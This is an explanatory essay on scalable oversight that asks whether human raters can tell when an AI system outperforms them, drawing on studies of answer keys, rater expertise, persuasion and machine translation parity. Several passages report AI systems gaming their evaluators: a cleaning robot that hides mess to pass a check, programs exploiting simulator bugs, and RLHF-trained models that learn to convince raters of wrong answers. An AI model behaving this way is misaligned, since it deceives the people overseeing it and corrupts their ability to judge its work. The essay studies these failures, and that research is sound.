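# Can human raters tell when a machine has surpassed them, and what can small user studies show about it?

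## What it means for a machine to surpass the people who rate it

Developers of AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge the systems' outputs, such as exam answers, summaries, diagnoses or code. Raters may be paid annotators on an online platform, ordinary users who mark a reply as helpful, or specialists, such as radiologists who read the same X-rays as a machine. They decide whether an output is correct, how good it is, or which of two outputs is better.

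Researchers use these judgements to test systems and to train them. For a test, they typically collect several people's answers to each question and choose one as correct by majority vote or a similar rule. The chosen answers form the answer key, and a system's reported accuracy is the share of them it matches. The most common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare outputs and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A rater's mistake makes a test score wrong, but it does more lasting harm in training because the system is then rewarded for repeating it.

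Raters have the hardest time judging outputs that surprise them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives two examples. In one game of Go, the program AlphaGo's 37th move was one that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Other programs have surprised their developers by exploiting a bug in the simulator they trained in. Developers want the first kind of surprise but not the second, and a rater who is weaker than the system at the task may have trouble telling them apart.

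### Too little time, or too little skill

The general problem is called scalable oversight, a term that has covered two different difficulties. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described it as the problem of "how to ensure safe behavior even given limited access to the true objective function". Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the owner would be after inspecting the room for a few hours. Such a long inspection is impractical for every round of training, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. The difficulty here is a lack of time, since the owner could tell whether the office was clean if he inspected it.

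Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as how to supervise AI models that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Giving raters more time may not help. Someone without medical training can study a model's advice all afternoon and still not know whether the research behind it has since been discredited. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two causes of the problem, the cost of frequent human evaluation and behaviour too complex for people to evaluate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) focuses on the gap in ability, which leaves supervisors able to offer only "weak supervision".

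Money eases the shortage of time, but it eases the shortage of skill only as long as there are better raters to hire. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same, so RLHF should start to fail at some point. Scalable oversight in this later sense means supervision that stays reliable when AI systems outperform their supervisors.

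### Three questions that need separate answers

There are three separate questions here: whether the machine is better than its raters, whether a rater can tell that a particular answer is right, and whether a rater can tell that the machine is better overall. A yes to one does not settle the others, though people often treat them as a single question.

A machine surpasses its raters when its true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, is higher than theirs, whether or not anyone can check those answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, call true accuracy "oracle accuracy" and distinguish it from agreement, the share of questions on which two judges give the same answer, right or wrong. Two annotators who make all the same mistakes agree perfectly. The researchers criticise many benchmarks for confusing the two, and they built a small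 test in which both can be measured. Ten online workers looked at 100 computer-generated images, each with 20 to 40 objects, and picked the most common colour or the most common shape. Exact counts gave the researchers the correct answers, which are unavailable for most tasks people care about. The workers were right about colour 83.6% of the time and about shape only 54.2% of the time.

Recognising a right answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A person who could never work out the two prime factors of a long number can multiply them and see that they fit. A diagnosis can seldom be checked so quickly. A rater can sometimes judge the machine overall without being able to judge its individual answers, just as a spectator who understands none of the moves at a chess tournament can still read the results table. Conversely, a rater can judge nearly every answer correctly and still be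 wrong about who is better (the arithmetic is given further on).

### Better at what, by what measure, and than whom

The word "surpassed" has no definite meaning until someone names a task, a measure and a reference group, the people with whom the machine is compared. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, shows why the task matters with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If such a system could defeat a champion but would lose to an amateur, whether it is good at chess would depend on which games count. The measure matters too. Burden notes that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but neither may be much good if the questions were trivial, and two systems that both score 99% may differ in ways that the test is too easy to reveal.

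Claims about superhuman machines have been least precise about which people the machine is compared with. In chess, it was the best player alive. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had calculated the "human" score in different ways on well-known tests of language understanding. For most tasks in SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of such tests, the human score was the majority vote of several annotators. For one SuperGLUE task, on whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it was an average over individual annotators. In SQuAD1.1, a reading-comprehension test, the researchers scored one worker's answer against other workers' answers, which probably makes people look worse than they are. On several tasks, people answered 100 sampled questions while the machines answered the whole test.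 Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language models at the time, but that the evidence did not show people to be ahead either.

A machine surpasses people when it is right more often, or does better work, than a named group of people on a named task. The choice of group matters, as an experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows. They tested a model whose ability lay between that of non-experts and experts, a design called sandwiching, on multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU. Four people working without help averaged 57.2%, and a vote of the same four, weighted by confidence, scored 66.0%. The model alone scored 65.6% at best, and a published estimate puts experts at 90%. The model was therefore about eight points ahead of the average person in the group, level with the group voting together, and some 24 points behind the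 experts.

### What a perfect machine would score

Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, take a test of yes/no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so Ben is equally likely to be wrong whether Anna is right or wrong. Anna's answers serve as the answer key.

A perfect machine matches the key whenever Anna is right, so it scores 90%. Ben matches it when he and Anna are both right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so he scores 82%. If a machine's true accuracy is *m* and its errors are independent of Anna's, it scores 0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*), or 0.1 + 0.8*m*.

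| Who answers | True accuracy | Score against Anna's key |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 90% | 82% |
| A machine with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| A perfect machine | 100% | 90% |
| A machine that copies Anna | 90% | 100% |

The copy scores highest. A machine can earn at most 90% on this test by being right, and any points beyond that come from repeating Anna's errors. A score of 90% doesn't identify the perfect machine either, because a machine that repeats all of Anna's errors and adds as many of its own also scores 90%, though it is right only 80% of the time. The score doesn't distinguish a mistake by the machine from a mistake in the key, since both count as mismatches.

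Anna now rates the perfect machine's 100 answers herself. She judges 90 of them correctly and marks the other ten wrong, though they are right. If she trusts her own answers, she will conclude that the machine is right 90% of the time and that she is better than it. She rates single answers well but gets the comparison backwards, because she is wrong on every question where the machine beats her.

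A machine can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, so the 82% is not a ceiling, although many researchers have treated it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, and the perfect machine above is a simple example. But beating 82% does not show that a machine is better than Ben, since the copy also beats 82% and is no more accurate than he is. Telling the perfect machine from the copy takes further assumptions or a different kind of evidence, and some methods do not need a trusted key.

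The example assumes that errors are independent, but people tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. In Xu and colleagues' shape task, a worker was right 54.2% of the time overall but 58.6% of the time when another worker was right about the same image. Shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. A machine trained on labels from people like Anna may learn their habitual errors along with their knowledge, which moves it some way towards the bottom row of the table.

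A more accurate answer key helps. If three people, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, take a majority vote, the vote is right 97.2% of the time, and a perfect machine scored against it gets 97.2%. Using the vote also changes the reference group. A machine that is right 95% of the time is better than each of the three but worse than the three voting together. The vote adds less accuracy if the three share errors.

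Errors in real answer keys are easy to find. Declerck and colleagues found the question "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" paired with a passage explaining that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The answer in the key is "true", so anyone who reads the passage and answers correctly loses the point. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a test of whether a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn. It estimates that about 97.1% of its own labels are correct, so a score much above that would mean agreement with labelling errors. The estimate rests on 197 clips checked by one listener, three of whose verdicts were wrong. The best model scored about 86%, so the quality of the key was not yet what limited its score.

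### Games, and work that has no final score

Games avoid this difficulty because their rules determine who wins. When AlphaGo beat legendary Go players, and when an OpenAI system beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, nobody had to judge the quality of a move. A spectator who didn't understand AlphaGo's 37th move could still count the wins. Burden's caution about Deep Blue applies here too, since a result covers only the opponents and conditions actually played, but the result doesn't depend on a rater's judgment.

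Reading an X-ray produces no final score of that kind, and on some such tests machines are now so close to specialists that the quality of the answer key decides which appears better. Earlier studies had reported expert-level results on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. A model scored 0.60 and radiologists 0.62 on F1, a measure that counts both missed findings and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on these images. Five radiologists had supplied the answer key, and three others took the test alongside the models. Where all five agreed, the three matched the key about 95% of the time, and their F1 for spotting medical devices in the image was more than 0.22 higher than that of either model. Where the five had split three to two, the three matched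 the key only 63% of the time, and the models scored slightly higher than they did on medical devices.

Elangovan and colleagues explain the drop by comparing a doctor to a biased coin. If a doctor sides with the majority of colleagues with probability 0.6, the expected score is 60%, and the chance of reaching 80 out of 100 is about 1.6 in 100,000. When colleagues are evenly split, a doctor scores the same as a coin flip. An average over all the images therefore hides the doctors' real lead, and the models' small advantage on the disputed images is poor evidence that they read those better. Because the analysis treats the majority's answer as correct, it can show that a machine trails the doctors but not that a machine is right where most of them are wrong.

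Developers have little established practice to rely on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

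## How a less able rater judges a more able machine, and where the judgement fails

Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one. Much expert work is like this, so a rater who lacks the skill to find the right answer also lacks the skill to recognise it when a machine supplies it. The psychologist David Dunning calls this the "predicament of the flawed evaluator" and adds that people often fail to recognise high competence in others.

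In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) turns this into a question about evidence. Its novice has no opinions on a subject, or too little confidence to use them, and must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Anna, in the earlier example, was not a novice in this sense, because she trusted her own answers. If she had doubted them, she would have needed other evidence.

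### What a novice can go by

A novice can examine the disputed issue itself or the people who testify about it. A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), describes the first approach as extremely unpromising, since training puts experts far ahead of the novice. Goldman takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and each kind of evidence has a different value when the expert is a machine.

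An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot determine from his own knowledge. He can still watch how two experts argue. If one answers every point the other makes and the other never manages an answer, Goldman takes that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. A rater reading a single machine's answer has no such dispute to watch, and if he argues with the machine himself, he may lose even though he is right. Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, is meant to provide that dispute.

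Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but he distrusts them because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more. A language model replies quickly and smoothly on nearly every subject, so a rater can infer almost nothing from its manner. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), described later, AI systems averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while champion debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

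Agreement among experts seems more promising, and Goldman shows with a short calculation when it is worth something. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A machine that is right 80% of the time on such questions tells him that it is true. The machine gives that answer 80% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. If a second machine of the same accuracy agrees, and its errors are independent of the first machine's, the odds rise fourfold again, to 16:1 or 94%. In general, the second opinion multiplies the odds by

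P(second machine agrees | first machine is right) ÷ P(second machine agrees | first machine is wrong).

A second machine that always agrees with the first adds no evidence, because it agrees as often when the first is wrong as when it is right, a ratio of 1. The same is true of a machine that agrees 95% of the time in both cases. A machine that repeats 95% of the first one's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones multiplies the odds that the first is right by about 1.36, which brings the probability to 84%, not 94%. Two language models that learned from much the same text may share many errors, and a rater can't tell from their agreement alone whether they do.

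In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For a rater, this dispute matters less than how often a second machine repeats the first one's mistakes, and measuring that requires some questions with known answers.

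Judging people by their credentials is still judging them by agreement, because examiners certify those who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Specialists can appraise a machine that is less able than they are, as they do in sandwiching experiments. Once a machine surpasses the best specialists, nobody can appraise it this way.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A developer's claims about its own model warrant similar caution. The model itself has no financial interest, but training on raters' approval can distort its answers in a comparable way.

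Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can infer that she knows something they don't. They can judge a mechanic the same way, by whether the car runs. Luck is a poor explanation when only a few of thousands of possible answers would have worked.

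A machine's track record is often easier to obtain than a person's. Goldman points out that a juror cannot investigate an expert witness's past performance. But a developer can test a model on a thousand old forecasting questions in an afternoon, as long as the answers were not in its training data. This works only for questions whose outcomes can later be checked. No later event shows whether a summary of a long report was fair. An updated model may also perform differently from the version that was tested.

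### When checking is easier than doing

A less able rater can still judge a machine's answer if he can check it without being able to produce it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies this case with a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. In one example, an organiser has to decide whether a conference schedule from a language model is free of conflicts. She can compare a speaker's slot with the speaker's stated availability without knowing how to build a schedule. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and she picks one to check at random, a faulty schedule fails her check with a probability of at least 1/*J*.

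That guarantee is weak if *J* is large. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, ten different checks find the conflict only one time in five. Some tasks allow far better checks. To test a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a verifier can multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the second matrix and then by the first, and compare the result with the claimed product times the same column. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices by each other. A wrong product passes the test at most half the time, so it passes ten such tests less than once in a thousand. Each test has an even chance of revealing an error in a single cell of the product, whereas the organiser finds a conflict in the schedule only by happening to check it.

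Zhang and colleagues also allow for the rater's mistakes. Their procedure rejects a claim as soon as it fails one check, so each added check helps catch false claims but also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected by mistake. If a rater carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim may survive ten checks only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Smaller checks can help if people make fewer mistakes on them. In one worked example, five random checks of a matrix product met the researchers' targets for both kinds of error, while a single full multiplication requiring the same effort did not. However, the researchers assumed the difficulty of each check and did not measure it on people. They also ran simulations on difficult exam questions with a second language model as the verifier. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that survived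 the verifier's challenges without revision were more accurate than the rest.

People can also stop checking work they are able to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code, with fewer human review comments per line. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fewer comments do not prove worse review, but the paper argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand.

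### Failing to notice that one has been surpassed

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested whether weak performers can recognise better work. They gave 84 students at Cornell University a grammar test of 20 questions. Four to six weeks later they invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter, and asked each to grade five classmates' tests. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class.

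The researchers then calculated the correlation between each grader's grades and the true scores, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.66 among the top students and 0.37 among the bottom ones. The top students misjudged each test by about 1.8 questions on average, and the bottom students by about 3.5. The bottom students had put their own results at about the 61st percentile of the class, when they were actually at the 10th, and they did not lower their estimates after seeing better work. The top students raised theirs after finding that their classmates had done worse than they had expected.

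Thirty-six graders is a small sample, and the difference between the two correlations is barely statistically significant. The weaker graders could still judge ability to some extent, since their correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. If their mistakes were random, they would tend to cancel out over many tests, and even a poor grader would eventually learn which of two people was better. But mistakes don't cancel out when a grader repeats them, for instance by marking every correct use of an unfamiliar rule as an error. Anna makes this kind of mistake, so a thousand more questions would only make her more certain of the wrong conclusion.

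Most criticism of Kruger and Dunning concerns a different and more famous claim in their paper, that the least skilled overestimate themselves the most. In their logic experiment, with 45 students, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th and estimated the 68th. A pattern like this can appear even if all the students have equal insight into their own performance. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, would overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, would underestimate by 22.5.

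Luck adds to the effect. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so a sensible estimate of their own ability looks inflated next to their score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, reduced the problem by measuring skill on one set of puzzles and self-estimates on another. Their 151 participants, students and graduates, solved 48 puzzles and then 90 more, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of the 90. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, as they should have been. The researchers concluded that the famous pattern was a statistical artefact and was not caused by differences in self-knowledge.

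Others defend the original account. Kruger and Dunning reported in the same paper that training students in the skill they lacked helped them see their limitations, which regression alone would not predict. *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found in five studies that poor performers lacked insight even when they had an incentive to be accurate. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) disputes a study in which people misjudged their own intelligence by the same amount, whatever their level.

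One result from McIntosh and colleagues supports the original concern, so this dispute matters less to how people rate machines than it might seem. The worse people were at the puzzles, the less well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. They traced this to the information people had about the puzzles, which poor performers used as efficiently as good performers did. A weak rater may therefore be suitably modest about his ability and still be unable to tell which answers are right.

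Some people also reject a machine after seeing it do better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well applicants to a business school would do. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. These participants had a track record, which is the evidence Goldman recommends, but they gave too much weight to the errors in it.

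*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) later found the opposite tendency. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may trust a machine too readily at first, then lose too much trust in it once they see it fail.

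### Believing in a superiority that is not there

A user who asks a language model a question usually sees an answer and an explanation, but no track record. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how certain the model was, people's confidence moved closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

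The models in that study are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the related question of whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, participants exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader. In most of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

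The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When they came back, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

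The systems' advantage seems to have come from how much material they presented. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

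This study measured changes in attitude, not the accuracy of ratings. A policy proposal has no answer key, so changing one's view of it is not necessarily a mistake, and nobody asked the participants to verify anything. A paid rater with time and sources might do better. But the mechanism resembles the one Steyvers and colleagues found, in which more material convinces people whether or not it is correct. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that is little help to a rater who judges an answer within minutes of reading it.

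Training can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output and compared the verdicts with known answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. These figures describe models much weaker than today's, but training on the approval of raters who cannot check the work still rewards models for convincing them, whether or not the work is correct.

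Training can also make a model's answers easier to check. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment from the same year in which developers trained a model to write solutions that a weaker system could check, and people with limited time then found the solutions easier to check too. They also cite a study of fact-checking in which explanations from a language model made people work faster, but people accepted the model's convincing wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022, when some of their participants gave wrong answers with high confidence after consulting the model.

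### How the worse machine can win more approval

A little algebra connects the two errors. Let *m* be the machine's true accuracy, *t* the rate at which raters accept its right answers, and *f* the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. Out of all its answers, a share *m* is right, and raters accept *t* of those. A share 1 − *m* is wrong, and raters accept *f* of those. So

approval rate = *m·t* + (1 − *m*)·*f*.

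In a hypothetical comparison, one machine is right 90% of the time and writes plainly, so raters accept 90% of its correct answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. The other is right 70% of the time but writes so persuasively that raters accept 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones.

| | *m* | *t* | *f* | Approval rate | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
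| Plain machine | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive machine | 70% | 95% | 90% | 93.5% | 28.9% |

The worse machine's approval rate is more than nine points higher than the better machine's. If a developer chose it for that reason, the share of approved answers that are wrong would be eight times as high.

Approval can also fall as a machine improves. Suppose a third machine is right 98% of the time but uses unfamiliar methods, so raters accept only 80% of its right answers. They accept 30% of its wrong ones, the same as for the plain machine. Its approval rate is 79%, lower than the plain machine's, although it makes a fifth as many mistakes. Raters underrate the better machine in this way when they reject what they don't understand, as a Go player might have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move.

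Rearranging the formula gives *f* + *m*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for two machines, and raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones, the more accurate machine always gets more approval, even from poor raters. The ranking goes wrong only when the machines affect the raters differently. If a developer measured *t* and *f* on the plain machine and used them to calculate the persuasive machine's accuracy from its approval rate, he would get (0.935 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 106%. He could tell from this impossible result that the rates had changed. If the persuasive machine had won 84% approval, the same calculation would have given a believable 90%.

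The formula also shows that when raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, training on approval rewards a machine less for being right and more for being convincing. For the plain machine, ten more points of accuracy add six points of approval, while ten more points of *f*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, add one. For the persuasive machine, the same increase in accuracy adds half a point, and the same increase in *f* adds three. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, *f* rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions. For a machine that is right half the time, that rise adds 12 points of approval with no gain in accuracy.

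## How the verdict changes with the choice of raters and of the people compared

The rates *t* and *f* in the formula above depend on the raters as well as on the machine. A professional translator notices mistakes that a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks on an online platform) misses, so the two can rank the same translations differently. The ranking also depends on who made the human translations the machine is compared with. Translation is the best-documented case, because one system's developers published their data along with their claim, and two other groups retested the claim within months.

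### A claim of parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, claimed that Microsoft's newest system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to machine translations and to human ones. They added that a machine can reach parity without being better than people or free of errors.

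The 2,001 test sentences came from the yearly competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Fifteen bilingual crowd workers took part in each of six rounds. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, so "better" meant closer in meaning. The researchers occasionally included a deliberately damaged translation and discarded the ratings of workers who failed to notice.

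The workers rated nine English versions, three of them by people. These were the average scores when the researchers combined three rounds on the same sentences, with at least 1,827 ratings per version:

| English version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
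| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The system tied with the first human version and significantly beat the other two. If the researchers had compared it only with WMT's translation, they could have announced that it had surpassed people by seven points. But they knew that WMT's version contained errors, and they reported that many crowd workers who supply such translations have only a basic grasp of one of the languages.

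Their definition also makes parity easier to reach with a smaller test. If raters prefer the human translation in 104 of 178 comparisons, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the machine has not reached parity. If they preferred it in 26 of 45, nearly the same share from a quarter as many ratings, chance would produce such a split about 37% of the time, and the machine would be judged to have reached parity.

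### Whole articles and Chinese originals

The figure of 104 out of 178 comes from the first re-test, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, for which Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with at least three years' experience. Four compared the Microsoft and human translations with the Chinese original and chose the one that expressed its meaning better. Four others saw only the English and chose the better text. Both groups judged single sentences in random order as well as whole news articles, and they could declare a tie.

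| What the translators judged | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine's |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Only the first row shows no significant difference, and it is also the closest to Microsoft's test. Hiring professionals was not enough to overturn the result on meaning. They leaned slightly towards the machine when they saw one sentence at a time, but changed their preference when they could read the whole article.

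An article about a new app shows why raters can miss errors when they see one sentence at a time. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot tell that the name changes, even with more skill or time, because the evidence is in the other sentences.

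The translators who saw only the English favoured the human version more strongly than those who compared its meaning with the original, which Läubli and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that those who compared meanings, most of them native speakers of Chinese, may have rated literal translations more leniently because these stay close to the original wording. If so, a rater's first language can affect the result even among professionals. The samples were small, and the sentence results come from only four of the eight translators, because the other four had read some of the same sentences in the articles.

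*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports a different weakness in the test. Only half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest came from English news that WMT's translators had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the translated half did have a less varied vocabulary.

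Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three researchers in language technology, all fluent in both languages, to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence. The raters worked through 49 articles in order and could always see the sentences before and after. Toral's team turned 6,675 pairwise comparisons into scores, with higher scores for translations that won more often.

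| Raters and texts | Human version | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, English originals | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| All five, Chinese originals | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Professionals, Chinese originals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Non-professionals, Chinese originals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The human translation was clearly ahead on texts originally written in Chinese and slightly behind on texts that had been translated into Chinese from English. Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers, who had judged single sentences. The human translation was significantly ahead in those scores too when only the sentences originally written in Chinese were counted. Including the easier sentences, which had been translated from English, had hidden this evidence against parity.

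The effect of expertise in this experiment is less certain. The non-professionals also preferred the human version, by a smaller margin, and a significant result in one group beside a non-significant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ. There were also only two professionals. They did agree with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130 among the non-professionals. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

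κ = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) ÷ (1 − *P*(E)),

where *P*(A) is how often two raters agree and *P*(E) is how often they would agree by luck. If luck alone produced agreement a third of the time, the professionals would have agreed on about 50% of comparisons and the non-professionals on about 42%. Even the professionals, then, often disagreed about which of two translations was better.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same texts

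Three years later, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared raters on a much larger scale. It used translations from the 2020 WMT competition, covering 1,418 passages from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. There were ten versions for each language pair, including three human ones for German and two for Chinese. Crowd workers, 276 for German and 70 for Chinese, rated each translated passage once on a scale from 0 to 6. Six professional translators used the same scale, with three ratings per passage.

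Another six professionals did not score the passages directly. They marked each error and classed it as major or minor, and the researchers converted the marks into penalty points, usually five for a major error and one for a minor one. All the professionals saw the versions in random order, without knowing which system or person had produced them. These are the rankings of four of the ten versions from Chinese into English:

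| Version | 2020 competition | Crowd workers | Professionals, rating | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation | not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Second human translation | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

Both groups of professionals ranked the second human translation ahead of every machine. The competition ranked it last, behind eight machines, which would have led readers to conclude that machines had surpassed translators. The competition's 115 raters for this language pair were crowd workers. They also had less information than the professionals, because they compared each version with another human translation and did not see the Chinese text. But the crowd workers in the third column did see the Chinese text, and they still ranked the second human translation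 seventh.

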